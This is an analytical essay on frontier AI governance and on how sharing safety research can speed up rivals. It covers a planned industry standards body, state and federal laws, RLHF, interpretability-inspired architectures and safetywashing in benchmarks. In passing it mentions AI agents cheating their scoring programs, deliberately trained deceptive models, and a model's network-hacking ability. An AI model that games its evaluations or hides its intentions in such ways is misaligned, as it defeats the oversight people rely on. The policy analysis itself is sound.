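OpenAI said on September 15 that it was working with Anthropic and Google on a standards body, according to *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (The Straits Times, 2026). Later that month, *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* (The Information, 2026) reported that the three companies hoped to launch it by the end of the year or early in 2027, without government oversight. Its tentative name was the Standards Authority for Frontier AI.

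The Authority's tasks would include setting standards for pre-release testing and incident reporting, and certifying outside auditors. It might also define what companies must do to keep their existing voluntary promises, according to 李 (2026), in *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, a summary for a Chinese financial site. That could fill the gap left by the Paris call. The organisers had not decided whether the Authority should test models itself, or how it would divide the work with CAISI, the government's testing body.

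The companies modelled the plan on FINRA, the industry-funded body that regulates American brokerage firms. The comparison is weakest on enforcement. Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, notes that nobody has set out what enforcement powers the AI version would have. American law requires most brokers who deal with the public to join FINRA, and a federal agency supervises it. FINRA can fine or expel a member, and expulsion generally puts a broker out of that business. An AI company that left a purely voluntary Authority could keep selling the same models.

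The companies had wanted federal oversight. According to 李, the White House drafted an order for a public-private body, but the effort stalled after Zuckerberg and Nvidia's Jensen Huang publicly opposed it. The White House then told the three companies to agree on standards among themselves first.

In the public evidence, the Authority is a plan rather than a working organisation. In December the signatories of the White House Accord agreed to coordinate through the existing Frontier Model Forum, and neither CNA's nor TNOnline's account of that meeting mentions the Authority.

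### State laws

California, New York and Illinois have passed laws for frontier developers. A law can bind companies that would never sign a voluntary agreement. Since no leading developer wants to give up customers in California or New York, a rule there affects all of them and gives none an advantage.

The table compares the laws of California and New York with the FRONTIER Act, a federal bill that Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced in July 2026. Only very large models take more than 10^26 calculations to train.

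| Law or bill | Who it binds | What it requires | Main penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Developers of models above 10^26 operations, with most duties falling on those whose yearly revenue exceeds $500 million | A published safety framework that the developer must follow; reports of serious incidents, normally within 15 days | Up to $1 million per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Large frontier developers, with the same revenue threshold | A similar framework; incident reports within 72 hours | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million for later violations |
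| FRONTIER Act, July text | Developers of models above 10^26 operations, with duties that grow with revenue | Registration, a public framework, incident reports and yearly outside audits | Up to $10 million per violation per day for defying an emergency order |

The Illinois law came next, shortly before an early draft of the federal bill appeared in June, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) warned that this draft could override all three state laws.

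California's law lets the state enforce a framework that was voluntary, which adds real assurance. But the company still writes the framework, so a developer that promises less has less to comply with. It can also weaken its promises later if it publishes the change and its reasons. A law like this could punish Anthropic for secretly breaking a pledge to pause, but it couldn't stop the company from openly withdrawing the pledge.

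The fines are also small. A company with revenue of $50 billion a year takes in $1 million about every ten minutes. A fine of that size may still hurt the company by bringing bad publicity or lawsuits, but it can hardly outweigh the profits from winning a race.

### The FRONTIER Act and its revision

The federal bill would take the same idea further. *The FRONTIER Act* (2026), from the office of Rep. Lori Trahan, defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage. The government would license independent organisations to assess whether the largest developers' frameworks and precautions were adequate, so publishing a weak framework and following it would not be enough. The bill's revenue tiers begin at $50 million and $5 billion, according to PolicyRisk's summary.

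The government could also revoke the licence of an assessor whose work proved unreliable. Fathom (2026), a nonprofit that has long promoted this model, sees this as a way to keep assessors honest. Licensed assessors would have more to lose than the auditors companies can hire under the White House Accord, who don't need a licence. An assessor may still go easy on a company whose business it wants to keep, so the system depends on the government checking the assessors' work.

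Under the FRONTIER Act, the Commerce Secretary could order a developer to suspend or restrict a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The developer could demand a quick hearing at which the Secretary would have to justify the order, and could then go to court. *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026) adds that federal officials could not restrict a frontier model on these grounds in any other way, and that wilful violations would be crimes. Developers would at least know the procedure in advance, unlike Anthropic when the government imposed export controls on Fable.

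A company at the $5 billion threshold has revenue of about $14 million a day, so the maximum fine of $10 million a day would take most of it. For a company ten times that size, the fine would take about 7%. An order to withdraw a model would probably hurt more than the fine, since the company couldn't sell the model. In the game, the order would remove the reward for being fast, while the fine would only reduce it.

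But the emergency power covers only imminent catastrophes. A developer could halve its testing time for years without creating a danger that obvious. Fathom wanted Congress to give the government powers to make companies fix weaknesses earlier. Without those powers, the bill would deter the most reckless releases much more than it would deter ordinary corner-cutting.

In November Trahan released an outline of a revised version. The July text would have stopped states from imposing new duties on developers in areas such as outside audits and incident reporting. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports that the revision would leave stricter state laws in place and override only weaker ones. Lau and colleagues cite a Politico report that it would also widen incident reporting and require disclosures and audits when AI systems help build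 new models with little human involvement. The latter requirement matters for race pressure because automated research could let one developer pull ahead very quickly.

A federal minimum protects a careful developer better than a federal maximum. It stops rivals from going below a certain level and still lets states respond to a new danger before Congress does. Utah lawmaker Doug Fiefia objected to an earlier plan to block state laws for three years, saying "Three years is a lifetime in AI" (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (Broadband Breakfast, 2026) raises the practical difficulty that somebody has to decide whether a state law is more protective than the federal one.

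None of this is binding yet. Trahan had not released the full text by late November, and Obernolte, the Republican co-author, had not signed on to the changes. If Congress doesn't pass the bill before its term ends in early January, supporters will have to reintroduce it. Democrats will control both chambers in the new Congress, but Trump could veto the bill. His administration has opposed similar rules before. In February it called Fiefia's own bill "unfixable", and that bill then died in the Utah Senate, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026).

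Other countries can also set conditions for selling in their markets. Australia announced on November 10 that it would legislate to cover every frontier AI company operating there. The law would create a new regulator, require independent evaluation of models and rapid incident reports, and impose "significant penalties". Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026) notes that the government has not yet set the penalties or decided which models the law will cover. Such a law could apply to both American and Chinese companies, though a company could respond by leaving a small market.

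### Do the leaders write rules that shut out their competitors?

Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian AI developer Cohere, objects that leading companies write rules that shut out smaller developers and open-weight ones, which publish their models' weights for anyone to download. The objection is partly about cost. If a yearly audit cost $5 million, a company with $50 million in revenue would spend 10% of it on the audit, while a company with $5 billion would spend 0.1%. The large company could support the rule out of genuine concern and still welcome the burden it puts on the smaller one.

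The planned Standards Authority would set the criteria for which models need testing. Meta and many open-weight developers would probably be outside the first round, but could face the standards later if their models became capable enough. 李 reports that some in the industry fear the Authority could become a barrier to entry and that open-weight developers would have little say in its rules.

Some requirements are easier to meet for a company that keeps its model on its own servers. OpenAI can monitor how people use its models and switch one off, but a developer that has published its weights cannot shut down the copies that other people run. A standard that requires a shutdown switch may therefore effectively ban open weights above a certain capability, even if no one has openly argued for a ban.

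Leading developers can also draft rules that suit them in less obvious ways. In October 2026 someone leaked a bill that Anthropic had drafted, and safety advocates complained that it would make a dangerous model harder to stop. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* that the company said it would revise the draft. These critics thought the rules would be too weak, nearly the opposite of Gomez's worry, but both complaints come from letting a company help write the rules that will govern it.

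Supporters of the FRONTIER Act reply that its duties grow with the size of the developer. Scott Franklin, a Republican co-sponsor, said the bill focuses on the "handful of companies" developing the most advanced systems, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). A start-up that builds a product on someone else's model would have few obligations. Matt Schruers, who heads a technology trade group, argued that conflicting state requirements are especially costly for small companies, so a single national rule may help them.

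The chief executives of Meta and Nvidia, both huge companies, fought the White House's proposed body, which also counts somewhat against the idea that regulation simply protects the biggest companies. They may have had their own commercial reasons, as Meta has released open-weight models and Nvidia sells chips to nearly everyone. Cohere signed the Paris call, which suggests that a smaller developer can accept common standards when they don't come only from its largest competitors.

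The reply answers the complaint about cost well, but danger depends on what a model can do, and a small company can build a dangerous model or publish one that others misuse. Rules that fully cover such a company may drive it out of business, but if they exempt it, the leaders still face a fast rival, and in the game one fast rival can be enough to make caution a losing choice.

Lawmakers could reduce this conflict by basing requirements for paperwork, registration fees and board committees on a company's revenue, while basing requirements for dangerous-ability tests only on the model. Public money could pay for the tests at small companies. For open-weight models, the tests would have to come before release and include attempts to remove the safeguards, because the developer can't take the model back afterwards.

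## When does sharing safety work speed up rivals' capabilities?

Safety work can help a rival build more capable models in at least four ways. A method may make models more useful, research into how a model works may suggest a better design, a test may give developers a target to train towards, and a demonstration of danger may show which capabilities are possible.

This capability spillover is the time a publication saves a rival. Counting everything the rival gains can overestimate it, because the rival might have made many of the same gains anyway. If a rival uses a published idea in March and would otherwise have found it in May, the spillover is two months, however valuable the idea is.

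Even that can be too high. Suppose a published tool makes a rival's research 20% faster, and the rival would have built the same tool a month later. By the end of that month it has done 1.2 months of work, which puts it only about five days ahead of where it would have been.

The benefits are also smaller if rivals would soon have developed a safety method themselves, because publishing it makes them safer only until then.

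### Human feedback and ChatGPT

The longest-running argument about spillover concerns reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In RLHF, people compare a model's answers, a second model learns to predict which ones they prefer, and those predictions serve as rewards in further training of the first model.

Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, first wrote about the approach in 2015 and joined OpenAI in 2017 to develop it. He expected simple versions to fail eventually, because people can't reliably judge the work of a system that understands more than they do. But he wanted a basic version working so that researchers could study those harder problems. His team finished its first language-model project in 2019, later than he had planned. A follow-up paper made the method look almost ready for use, and some of his colleagues began applying it to products. OpenAI launched ChatGPT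 in November 2022, and analysts at the bank UBS estimated that it had 100 million monthly users by January.

Christiano (2023), in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, argued that RLHF research had done more good than harm. He thought RLHF had mattered little commercially, because training a model on examples of good answers worked nearly as well. He also thought that as RLHF became more valuable, someone was more certain to develop it. He guessed that his work at OpenAI from 2017 to 2020 had sped up AI progress by a few tenths of a percent, and brought powerful AI closer by a few days (0.3% of four years is about four days).

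One critic replied that ChatGPT had the same effect as about $10 billion of extra investment in AI capabilities, and credited RLHF with most of ChatGPT's success. The critic also doubted that others would have developed RLHF as soon, since the only other company with its own RLHF system was Anthropic, where many of the same people worked. But Google DeepMind had described Sparrow, a chatbot trained on human feedback, two months before ChatGPT came out. This only partly answers the critic, because one of Sparrow's researchers, Geoffrey Irving, had worked on RLHF with Christiano at OpenAI.

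Christiano thought ChatGPT succeeded mainly because it was free, easy to use and much better than the public expected. He said the difference between two earlier OpenAI models, one trained with RLHF and one without, was real but modest. However, OpenAI may have changed other things between the two.

The critic's best evidence was Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which became notorious in early 2023 for insulting users. If Microsoft had trained it without RLHF, as one outside observer guessed, its behaviour suggested that the alternatives weren't good enough for a commercial product. Another commenter noticed that the chatbot repeated itself in ways that older models without RLHF did not, and blamed poor training. We can't tell from either comparison how much RLHF mattered.

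The two sides disagreed less about timing than their language suggests. Christiano estimated that if OpenAI had not released ChatGPT, very powerful AI would have arrived 1 to 4 weeks later. The critic thought the delay would have been 8 to 16 weeks, partly because ChatGPT had set off a race between Google and Microsoft. Both figures are guesses about how much the release sped up everyone, including OpenAI. Such a speedup leaves less time for safety research, but it doesn't necessarily shrink the leader's lead.

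The estimates also concern a product launch, the release of ChatGPT. If OpenAI had released ChatGPT without publishing anything about RLHF, investors and competitors would probably have reacted similarly. The papers saved rivals some of the work of catching up, but neither side estimated that effect separately. In the five years between OpenAI's first published RLHF results and ChatGPT, few companies built products with the method. The launch therefore seems to have sped up rivals more than the papers did.

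Christiano also argued that holding RLHF back would have lost most of its benefit, because people would have underestimated AI for longer and then invested more suddenly once they noticed its potential. One sceptic asked whether people could have used the extra time to decide not to rush. That seems possible, but only if they could see the danger before they saw the commercial opportunity.

### From induction heads to Mamba

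Interpretability research studies how a model produces its answers. In 2022 Anthropic's researchers described "induction heads", small mechanisms inside a model that find an earlier occurrence of the current word and copy what followed it. On their research site, the Transformer Circuits Thread, they argued from evidence they called circumstantial that these mechanisms might explain most of a model's ability to learn from examples in its prompt.

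Other researchers used the finding to design models. Nearly all leading language models are transformers, which compare each word with every earlier one through a process called attention. This takes a lot of computation for long texts. State space models need less because they keep a running summary of fixed size, but in 2022 they were worse at language.

Fu, Dao and colleagues (2022) investigated why in *Hungry Hungry Hippos*. They gave small models a task based on induction heads, which required recalling what had followed a special symbol. A model with attention scored 100%, while two existing state space models scored 36% and 7%. The researchers then designed a new layer, H3, that could remember such items and compare them, and it also scored 100%.

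H3 also did better than the two earlier state space models on ordinary text. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, so lower is better. The better of the two earlier models scored 24.0, H3 scored 21.0 and a transformer scored 20.6. H3's design, which was guided partly by interpretability, closed most of the gap between the earlier models and the transformer.

Gu and Dao (2023), in *Mamba*, built on H3's design by making what the model remembers depend on its input, and cited the induction-head task as part of the intuition behind this. Mamba layers have since been used in large released models. Nvidia's *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) describes a 120-billion-parameter model that combines Mamba with attention. It produces text up to 2.2 times as fast as an open OpenAI model of similar size, though several other design changes contributed to its speed. Nvidia used the same combination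 in a 550-billion-parameter model (*Nemotron 3 Ultra*, 2026) and kept a Mamba-transformer hybrid for its next release (*Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning*, 2026).

Interpretability therefore did influence later designs. *Interpretability externalities case study*, a forum post about H3, described this type of design as unlikely to become the state of the art. A commenter added that, as far as they knew, no advance inspired by interpretability had contributed to state-of-the-art models. Nvidia's models make these assessments less reassuring, even if they aren't the most capable models available.

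But Anthropic's paper probably saved developers months at most. Fu and colleagues also tested hybrids that kept two layers of attention. The hybrid with H3 scored 19.6, and one with an older state space design scored 19.8. Both beat the transformer, so developers could have built a competitive hybrid of that size without H3. Researchers also had similar memory tests before 2022, and Gu and Dao mention earlier attempts to let a model's memory depend on its input. The estimate of months is a judgement, because the hybrids were small and Mamba's mechanism might have taken longer to find without the induction-head task.

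The safety benefit is uncertain as well. In their survey of the field, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) consider it unclear whether present methods can deal with the crucial failures that ordinary testing misses. Some interpretability work, however, carries little risk of speeding up rivals' capabilities. A rival that cares only about capability has no reason to copy models designed to be easy to understand, because they typically do worse than ordinary ones on large, complex tasks (*Locate, Steer, and Improve*, 2026).

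### When a safety test becomes a target

Once a safety test is published, every developer can try to improve their models' scores on it. If a model can score well simply by being more capable, these efforts may make rivals' models more capable without making them much safer.

Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, measured how closely safety tests tracked general capability. They collected 26 chat models' scores on a dozen ordinary tests of knowledge, reasoning and mathematics. They then used principal component analysis to find the single combination of those scores that varied most between models. This combination accounted for about 71% of the variation, and they used it as each model's capability score.

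Next they ranked the models by capability and by their results on each safety test, with higher scores always meaning safer. A correlation of 100% means the two rankings are the same, and a negative correlation means more capable models tend to score as less safe. The researchers treated anything below 40% as low. For comparison, the ordinary capability tests correlated with each other at 67.5% on average.

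| Test | What a high score is meant to show | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral considerations | 82% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81% |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers that people prefer | 79% |
| GPQA | Answering very hard science questions | 78% |
| Human-written jailbreaks | Refusing harmful requests despite tricks | −31% |
| Sycophancy | Not simply agreeing with the user | −67% |
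| WMDP, biosecurity | Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | −88% |

Ren and colleagues found that about half of the safety tests they studied were highly correlated with capability. They warned that companies could present ordinary capability progress as safety progress, which they called safetywashing.

GPQA, a set of hard science questions, shows how a safety test can become a capability target. It was meant to help researchers study how people can supervise AI systems that know more than they do. Developers now routinely use GPQA scores to advertise how good their models are at science. The test probably saved them little time, though, because they had plenty of other hard questions to train and test on.

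A correlation can show that capable models do well on a test, but it doesn't measure spillover, because it doesn't show that training for the test makes a model more capable. The models also ranged from tiny to fairly large, and such a wide range tends to raise correlations. Correlations might be much lower among equally advanced models.

These results are dated, because all the models are from 2024 or earlier. More recent audits give a rough idea of how much safety scores can differ from capability. In Meta's Petri audit, for example, Gemini 3.1 Pro did far worse than GPT-5.5, although both were advanced models. Petri therefore seems to measure something besides capability, but a handful of models is too few for a useful correlation.

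How a developer scores a test can matter as much as the questions. Ren and colleagues compared two measures of calibration (whether a model's confidence matches how often it is right). On the same questions, one measure had a 95.5% correlation with accuracy and the other had a 20.1% correlation. If a developer publishes the second measure, rivals can't do well on it just by making their models more accurate.

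### Did Mythos Preview show rivals what to build?

A demonstration can help a rival even if it includes no technical detail. The Soviet Union was already working on an atomic bomb in August 1945, but two weeks after Hiroshima its leaders set up a powerful new committee to speed up the project. They had learned from the explosion that a bomb would work and was worth spending heavily on.

Anthropic's April 2026 disclosures about Claude Mythos Preview's hacking ability could have had a similar effect. Competitors learned from them that such an ability was within reach, and the alarm among officials and banks showed them how valuable it was.

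There is no good public evidence that a rival changed its plans because it heard about Mythos. OpenAI is the most obvious candidate, given the Hugging Face break-in and Astra's hacking ability. But its agents were already reaching the internet in late May. Two months is very little time to plan, train and test a new frontier model, so OpenAI had probably started work on those agents before it heard about Mythos. It had longer to adjust Astra's training, but it has not said that it did so.

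A close competitor may learn little from such a demonstration, because it can test its own models every few weeks and see their hacking ability improve. A government or a smaller company that had not considered hacking a priority could learn much more, and might start a project a year earlier. The time saved therefore depends on who sees the demonstration as well as on what the developer reveals.

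Internal records could show whether Mythos affected OpenAI or Google. If either company moved researchers or computing power to hacking in the weeks after April without an earlier plan to do so, that would be fairly strong evidence of spillover. Extra spending on defences would not count as spillover.

### Automated researchers can change subject

Anthropic's automated alignment researchers are AI agents that search for better training methods by trial and error, and little in this procedure is specific to alignment. Someone could replace the program that scores models for deception with one that scores them on mathematics, and ask the same agents to make models better at mathematics.

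The procedure may even suit capability research better than safety research. The agents need a quick score that they can't easily cheat, and checking an answer to a mathematics problem is easier than telling whether a model is honest. Anthropic's published code and its findings about how agents cheat would help with either kind of research.

However, the code is only a small part of such a system, which also needs a very capable model, chips and good tests. A rival that has these could probably write its own code within weeks. If the system made its research 20% faster, getting the code three weeks early would save about three and a half days.

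Sharing such a system could lose a developer more time if the system kept improving itself. A rival that used the agents to build better agents would get faster throughout the three weeks, so its advantage could keep growing afterwards. The published experiment doesn't show this, since its agents trained small models to behave better and didn't improve their own research ability. Methods that work on small models may also fail on large ones, which limits what a rival could gain from the same cheap experiments.

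### Why spillover is usually small

Christiano's most general argument is that if a safety team accidentally discovers a way to make AI more capable, somebody else would probably have found it soon anyway. Safety researchers are a small share of the people working on AI, and most of them aren't trying to make it more capable. Far more people search for capability improvements full-time.

A commenter on the H3 post gave a second reason. Revealing another way to make a model more capable may not help a rival at all if many ways exist, whereas revealing one workable alignment method could help enormously if such methods are hard to find. If both conditions hold, the same publication could save years of safety research but only days of capability research.

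This holds only if alignment is hard because good methods are rare. If it is hard instead because each method needs years of further work, publishing an early result won't save much time on safety, while rivals may be able to use the parts that improve capabilities immediately.

Another of Christiano's critics argued that his work on RLHF made no difference if other people would have developed it anyway, and sped up dangerous technology if they would not have. Christiano replied that doing something sooner, or in a different way, matters in both cases. Any harm also has to be weighed against the benefits. This seems right, but it means that a developer can't defend a publication just by saying that its capability gains were inevitable, because its safety benefits may have been inevitable too.

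### When spillover outweighs the safety gain

Sharing safety work is most dangerous when a rival uses the parts of a publication that improve capabilities and ignores the rest. A careless company has an obvious reason to adopt a more efficient design, but no reason to run the safety checks that inspired it. The publication then makes that company no safer, so saving it even a few days of development increases the risk.

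Suppose a rival's project has a 10% chance of causing a disaster, and a shared method would cut this to 8%. If there is a 50% chance that the rival uses the method, sharing it lowers the risk by one percentage point on average. Suppose also that each month the rival gains on the leader adds half a percentage point of risk, because the leader has less time for testing. Sharing is then worthwhile only if it saves the rival less than two months.

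Most publications would pass this test easily, but a few could fail badly. If 19 out of 20 publications save rivals three days each and the last saves them a year, the average is only about three weeks. Yet that last publication adds six points of risk in exchange for one point of safety. A good record over many publications is therefore weak evidence that the next will be safe. A participant in the H3 discussion similarly said that so few advances last that researchers learn little from each case, while a single important one could have a very large effect.

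A safety method with no commercial use does little to speed up rivals' capabilities, but careless rivals are also less likely to adopt it for safety. RLHF spread because it improved products, and DeepSeek similarly adopted Constitutional AI to get better answers.

Some critics of interpretability therefore want researchers to focus on questions with a direct use in alignment, such as what a model values, and to avoid broad studies of how models learn. This should reduce spillover, but broad studies are more likely to reveal problems that nobody knew to look for.

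### Signs to check before release

A developer can't observe what its rivals would have done without a publication, but it can look for signs before release:

- **Gains outside safety.** The developer can train two models with the same computing power, one with the new method, and compare them on ordinary tests of coding, mathematics and speed. For a new safety test, it can train a model to do well on that test and see whether unrelated abilities improve.
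- **How quickly others could repeat it.** A few capable researchers who have not seen the work can try to reproduce it from a one-sentence summary. If they succeed in two weeks, the technical details are unlikely to save a strong rival much more than that.
- **Surprise.** Those researchers already know that the result is possible, so their speed doesn't show what the summary itself gives away. Another group can forecast beforehand what models will be able to do over the next year. A result that they expected within months reveals little, while one that they thought was years away could change a rival's plans.
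- **A change of purpose.** If someone can turn a safety tool into a capability tool by replacing one scoring program, the developer should judge it as both.
- **Who lacks it.** An idea that every leading developer already uses may still help a less careful company that is further behind.

The developer should have people with different interests make these estimates. Its researchers want to publish and may underestimate the spillover, while its managers may overestimate it because secrecy also protects their products. The developer can record each estimate of the time saved and later check it against rivals' papers and product launches. If rivals independently report an idea a month after the developer decided to withhold it, withholding it gained at most a month.

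## What should a leader share, with whom and when?

A leader could avoid capability spillover by publishing nothing, but its rivals would get none of its safety work. Karnofsky thought AI companies should learn to decide case by case what to share, though he expected their early attempts to be clumsy.

Karnofsky argued for selective sharing because different developers would use the same information differently. He thought everyone should hear that AI may be dangerous and learn techniques that mainly make it safer, because even a careless developer may fix a fault once someone points it out. But some information, including much evidence of danger, could also speed up careless rivals, so he wanted companies to be able to share it with cautious developers without making it public. He thought no rival should get the weights of a powerful unaligned model, because a careless company could deploy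 it with little further work.

He did not say how to decide who counts as cautious. A simple calculation helps show what a leader would need to know about a rival.

### A break-even calculation

All the numbers in this example are invented. A rival has a 50% chance of deploying a powerful system, and a 20% chance of causing a catastrophe if it does, so the risk from this rival is 10%. The leader has an alignment method that would cut the 20% to 12%. If sharing it had no other effect, the risk would fall to 6%.

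But the rival may become more likely to deploy. Spillover could help it finish its system, or it could offset part of the safety gain by taking a chance it would otherwise have avoided. If its chance of deploying rises to 60%, the risk is 7.2%, which is still an improvement. At 90% the risk is 10.8%, and the leader should have kept the method to itself. The break-even point is where

d × 12% = 10%, so d is about 83%.

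The leader's system could also cause a catastrophe, and a shorter lead leaves the leader less time to test it. Suppose the risk from the leader's system is 5%, independent of the rival's, and rises by half a percentage point for each month of lead lost. Before sharing, the chance that at least one of them causes a catastrophe is 14.5%. The last column of the table shows how much lead the leader could lose by sharing before the total risk exceeded 14.5%.

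| Rival's chance of deploying after sharing | Risk from the rival | Lead the leader can afford to lose |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 6.0% | About 8 months |
| 60% | 7.2% | Nearly 6 months |
| 70% | 8.4% | Just over 3 months |
| 80% | 9.6% | Less than a month |
| 90% | 10.8% | None |

So far we have assumed that the rival always uses the method. Suppose instead that a cautious rival has a 90% chance of using it and a careless one only 20%, and that spillover raises either one's chance of deploying to 60%. The risk from the cautious rival then falls to about 7.7%, while the risk from the careless one rises to about 11%. Leaving aside the leader's own risk, sharing reduces risk only if the rival's chance of using the method is above about 42%.

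If sharing the method doesn't make deployment more likely, it helps even with the careless rival, whose risk falls from 10% to 9.2%. This supports Karnofsky's division. A leader needs to judge a rival's caution only when the information could also speed the rival up or encourage it to deploy.

### Who counts as cautious?

For this purpose, a cautious developer is one that will probably use a shared safety method and won't use the rest of the information to speed up its own work. Karnofsky noted that a developer can also be dangerous because of what it would do with an aligned system. A company or government could therefore be very careful about alignment and still be a bad recipient.

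The most obvious way to judge a company is by its past conduct, which is hard to fake when the company gave something up to be cautious, such as by delaying a product. How a company responded to an incident is a better guide than whether it had one, because a company that admits its mistakes gives others more to hold against it. If a leader counted only known incidents, Anthropic would look less careful than a company that had never searched its records.

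Karnofsky saw no failsafe way to decide how far to trust an AI company's leaders, because they can always argue that they need to move fast now to do good later. He still thought the usual opinion about which companies were more responsible was roughly right. He also disclosed that his wife was Anthropic's president and owned substantial shares in both Anthropic and OpenAI. A leading developer judging its competitors has at least as much reason to be biased, because concluding that they are all reckless would excuse it from sharing anything.

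An outside audit reduces this bias and can cover the recipient's current work, including work on unreleased models. Its value depends on how much access the auditor has and how free the auditor is to report bad news. An audit can't establish what a company will do later, when a rival is about to overtake it.

Security matters because information shared with a careful company may be stolen and end up with a careless one. It is probably the easiest of these qualities to check, since a leader can ask for a test in which specialists try to break in. But a leader can't tell from good security how a company will use what it receives.

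Commitments are more useful when they are binding. Anthropic's pledge to pause was voluntary, so the company could withdraw it. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, a research group, thought that by withdrawing it the company was dropping a "veneer of safety", according to the institute's *AI company Anthropic amends core safety principle amid growing competition in sector*. A contract about one piece of information is easier to enforce than a general pledge to be careful. It could limit the information to named safety staff, forbid its use for other research, and set damages for a breach. The leader still couldn't take the information back and would have to stay within the antitrust limits described earlier.

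A leader could require good security and a contract from every recipient, then use conduct and audits to decide how much to share. The most relevant conduct is what the recipient did with the last thing it received. The leader could start with a method that has little spillover and ask an outside evaluator to confirm that the recipient used it. If the recipient did, the leader could share something more sensitive. The evaluator's findings would also give the leader direct evidence about the adoption rate in the calculation, which a company's general reputation doesn't provide.

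In the Frontier Model Forum, companies instead share private warnings with the other members. The Forum still had only six members in June, according to its director, Meserole (2026). Membership is at best a rough sign that a company is cautious. Google, a member, waited nearly two months to tell the public about its model's break-ins. A non-member such as SpaceXAI would miss a warning even if it were eager to act on it. The Forum's *Progress Update* describes plans for a pilot exchange with non-members, starting with other frontier AI companies. The organisers will then have to decide whom to admit.

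### Four things a leader might share

The table applies this reasoning to a leader with a training fix, a test suite, a demonstration of deception and a detailed capability report. Its recommendations are judgements and would change with the details.

| Item | Recipient | Form | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training fix | Everyone if spillover is small, otherwise cautious developers | Full method, with code and data | As soon as a second team has reproduced it |
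| Test suite | Everyone for the software; evaluators and cautious developers for the current questions | Full method for the software; results only for the public on current questions | Software at once; old questions once new ones replace them |
| Demonstration of deception | Developers of affected models, then everyone | Full method if it uses a weak model; otherwise a summary with sample transcripts | A few weeks' private warning, then publication |
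| Detailed capability report | Government testers and defenders; cautious rivals; the public | Full report for testers and defenders; summary for rivals; result only for the public | Testers before deployment; defenders before attackers have similar tools; the public at release or once the main weaknesses have fixes |

Timing matters most for the training fix. If a rival begins a six-month training run in March, a fix that arrives in April may have to wait for the next model. The leader should therefore measure spillover while it checks whether the fix works. A fix that also makes models much better at coding should go only to cautious developers, at least until others have found the same improvement.

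The leader should release its test software separately from the questions, because developers can train their models on published questions. Any company can then use the software to run its own audits, while an evaluator keeps a separate set of questions private for comparing companies. Questions that themselves contain dangerous information should never be made public.

The industry already has a version of this for tests of whether AI could help someone make biological weapons. The Frontier Model Forum (2025) proposed three tiers of results: public, shared only with trusted experts, and private. Results stay in a narrower tier unless there is high confidence in sharing them more widely. This default makes sense for biology, where a single reader could misuse a detail, but it could be a mistake for a training fix, because rivals might train several less safe models while the leader waited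 to be sure.

A demonstration of deception needs a wide audience because it is meant to change the minds of sceptics, who are the least likely to be on a list of trusted recipients. Karnofsky placed demonstrations of powerful and dangerous systems among the things to share selectively. But a leader can often demonstrate the danger without using a powerful model. Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) describes deliberately training harmful traits into models too small to do much damage. A small model that hides its intentions reveals little about frontier models, so its developer can publish everything and let others repeat the experiment. However, a sceptic may reasonably doubt that a large model would behave the same way.

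The capability report is the hardest of the four. Saying that the model can break into a bank's network may be enough to warn the public, while listing the prompts and tools that made it possible would help attackers and competitors. Government testers need the full account to check the claim. In a brief on incident reporting, the Frontier Model Forum (2026) suggests that developers might voluntarily tell agencies about new capabilities and even preliminary test results. Early briefings give officials more time, but a preliminary result may be wrong, and a correction might not undo the alarm. The developer should say how sure it is and what further tests could change its conclusion.

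### Anthropic's publication policy

In 2023 Anthropic said it generally did not publish capability research, meaning work that makes models better at any sort of task, because it didn't want to speed up AI progress. It treated developing new methods for aligning models, and testing whether those methods work, as separate kinds of research.

The policy is clear that Anthropic would keep a faster training algorithm to itself, but it is less helpful for the methods that matter most in the break-even calculation. Anthropic counted RLHF and Constitutional AI as alignment work while acknowledging that such techniques are often economically valuable. It argued that commercially useful safety work could encourage developers to invest more in safety. That may well be true, but classifying a method as alignment work doesn't show how much it would speed up a careless rival.

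Anthropic also said it tried to be thoughtful about demonstrating frontier capabilities, even when it didn't publish the research behind them. It trained the first version of Claude in spring 2022 and used it for safety research instead of releasing it. The company began deploying Claude once the gap with the best public models had narrowed. Waiting limits what rivals can learn from a release, because they have already seen something similar. It also means giving up money and attention, and a company with a larger lead gives up more.

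Anthropic has since moved away from that approach. One critic claims that it gave early investors and staff the impression that it would not push the frontier, then released models that did push it, without clearly acknowledging that its policy had changed. In 2026, Anthropic announced Mythos Preview as a striking advance on its earlier models.

### The restricted release of Mythos Preview

Anthropic restricted access to Mythos Preview but published a great deal about it. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), its first for a model it had not made generally available, runs to more than 240 pages and includes the model's results on hacking tests. The company also published a technical account of how the model finds and exploits security holes.

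This was more open than the table recommends for a capability report. Because of this openness, software companies learned that they needed to prepare, and outsiders could examine Anthropic's reasons for holding the model back. But it may also have helped less advanced developers, particularly through the technical account. Publishing a shorter report and giving the full version only to defenders and government testers might have kept most of the benefit.

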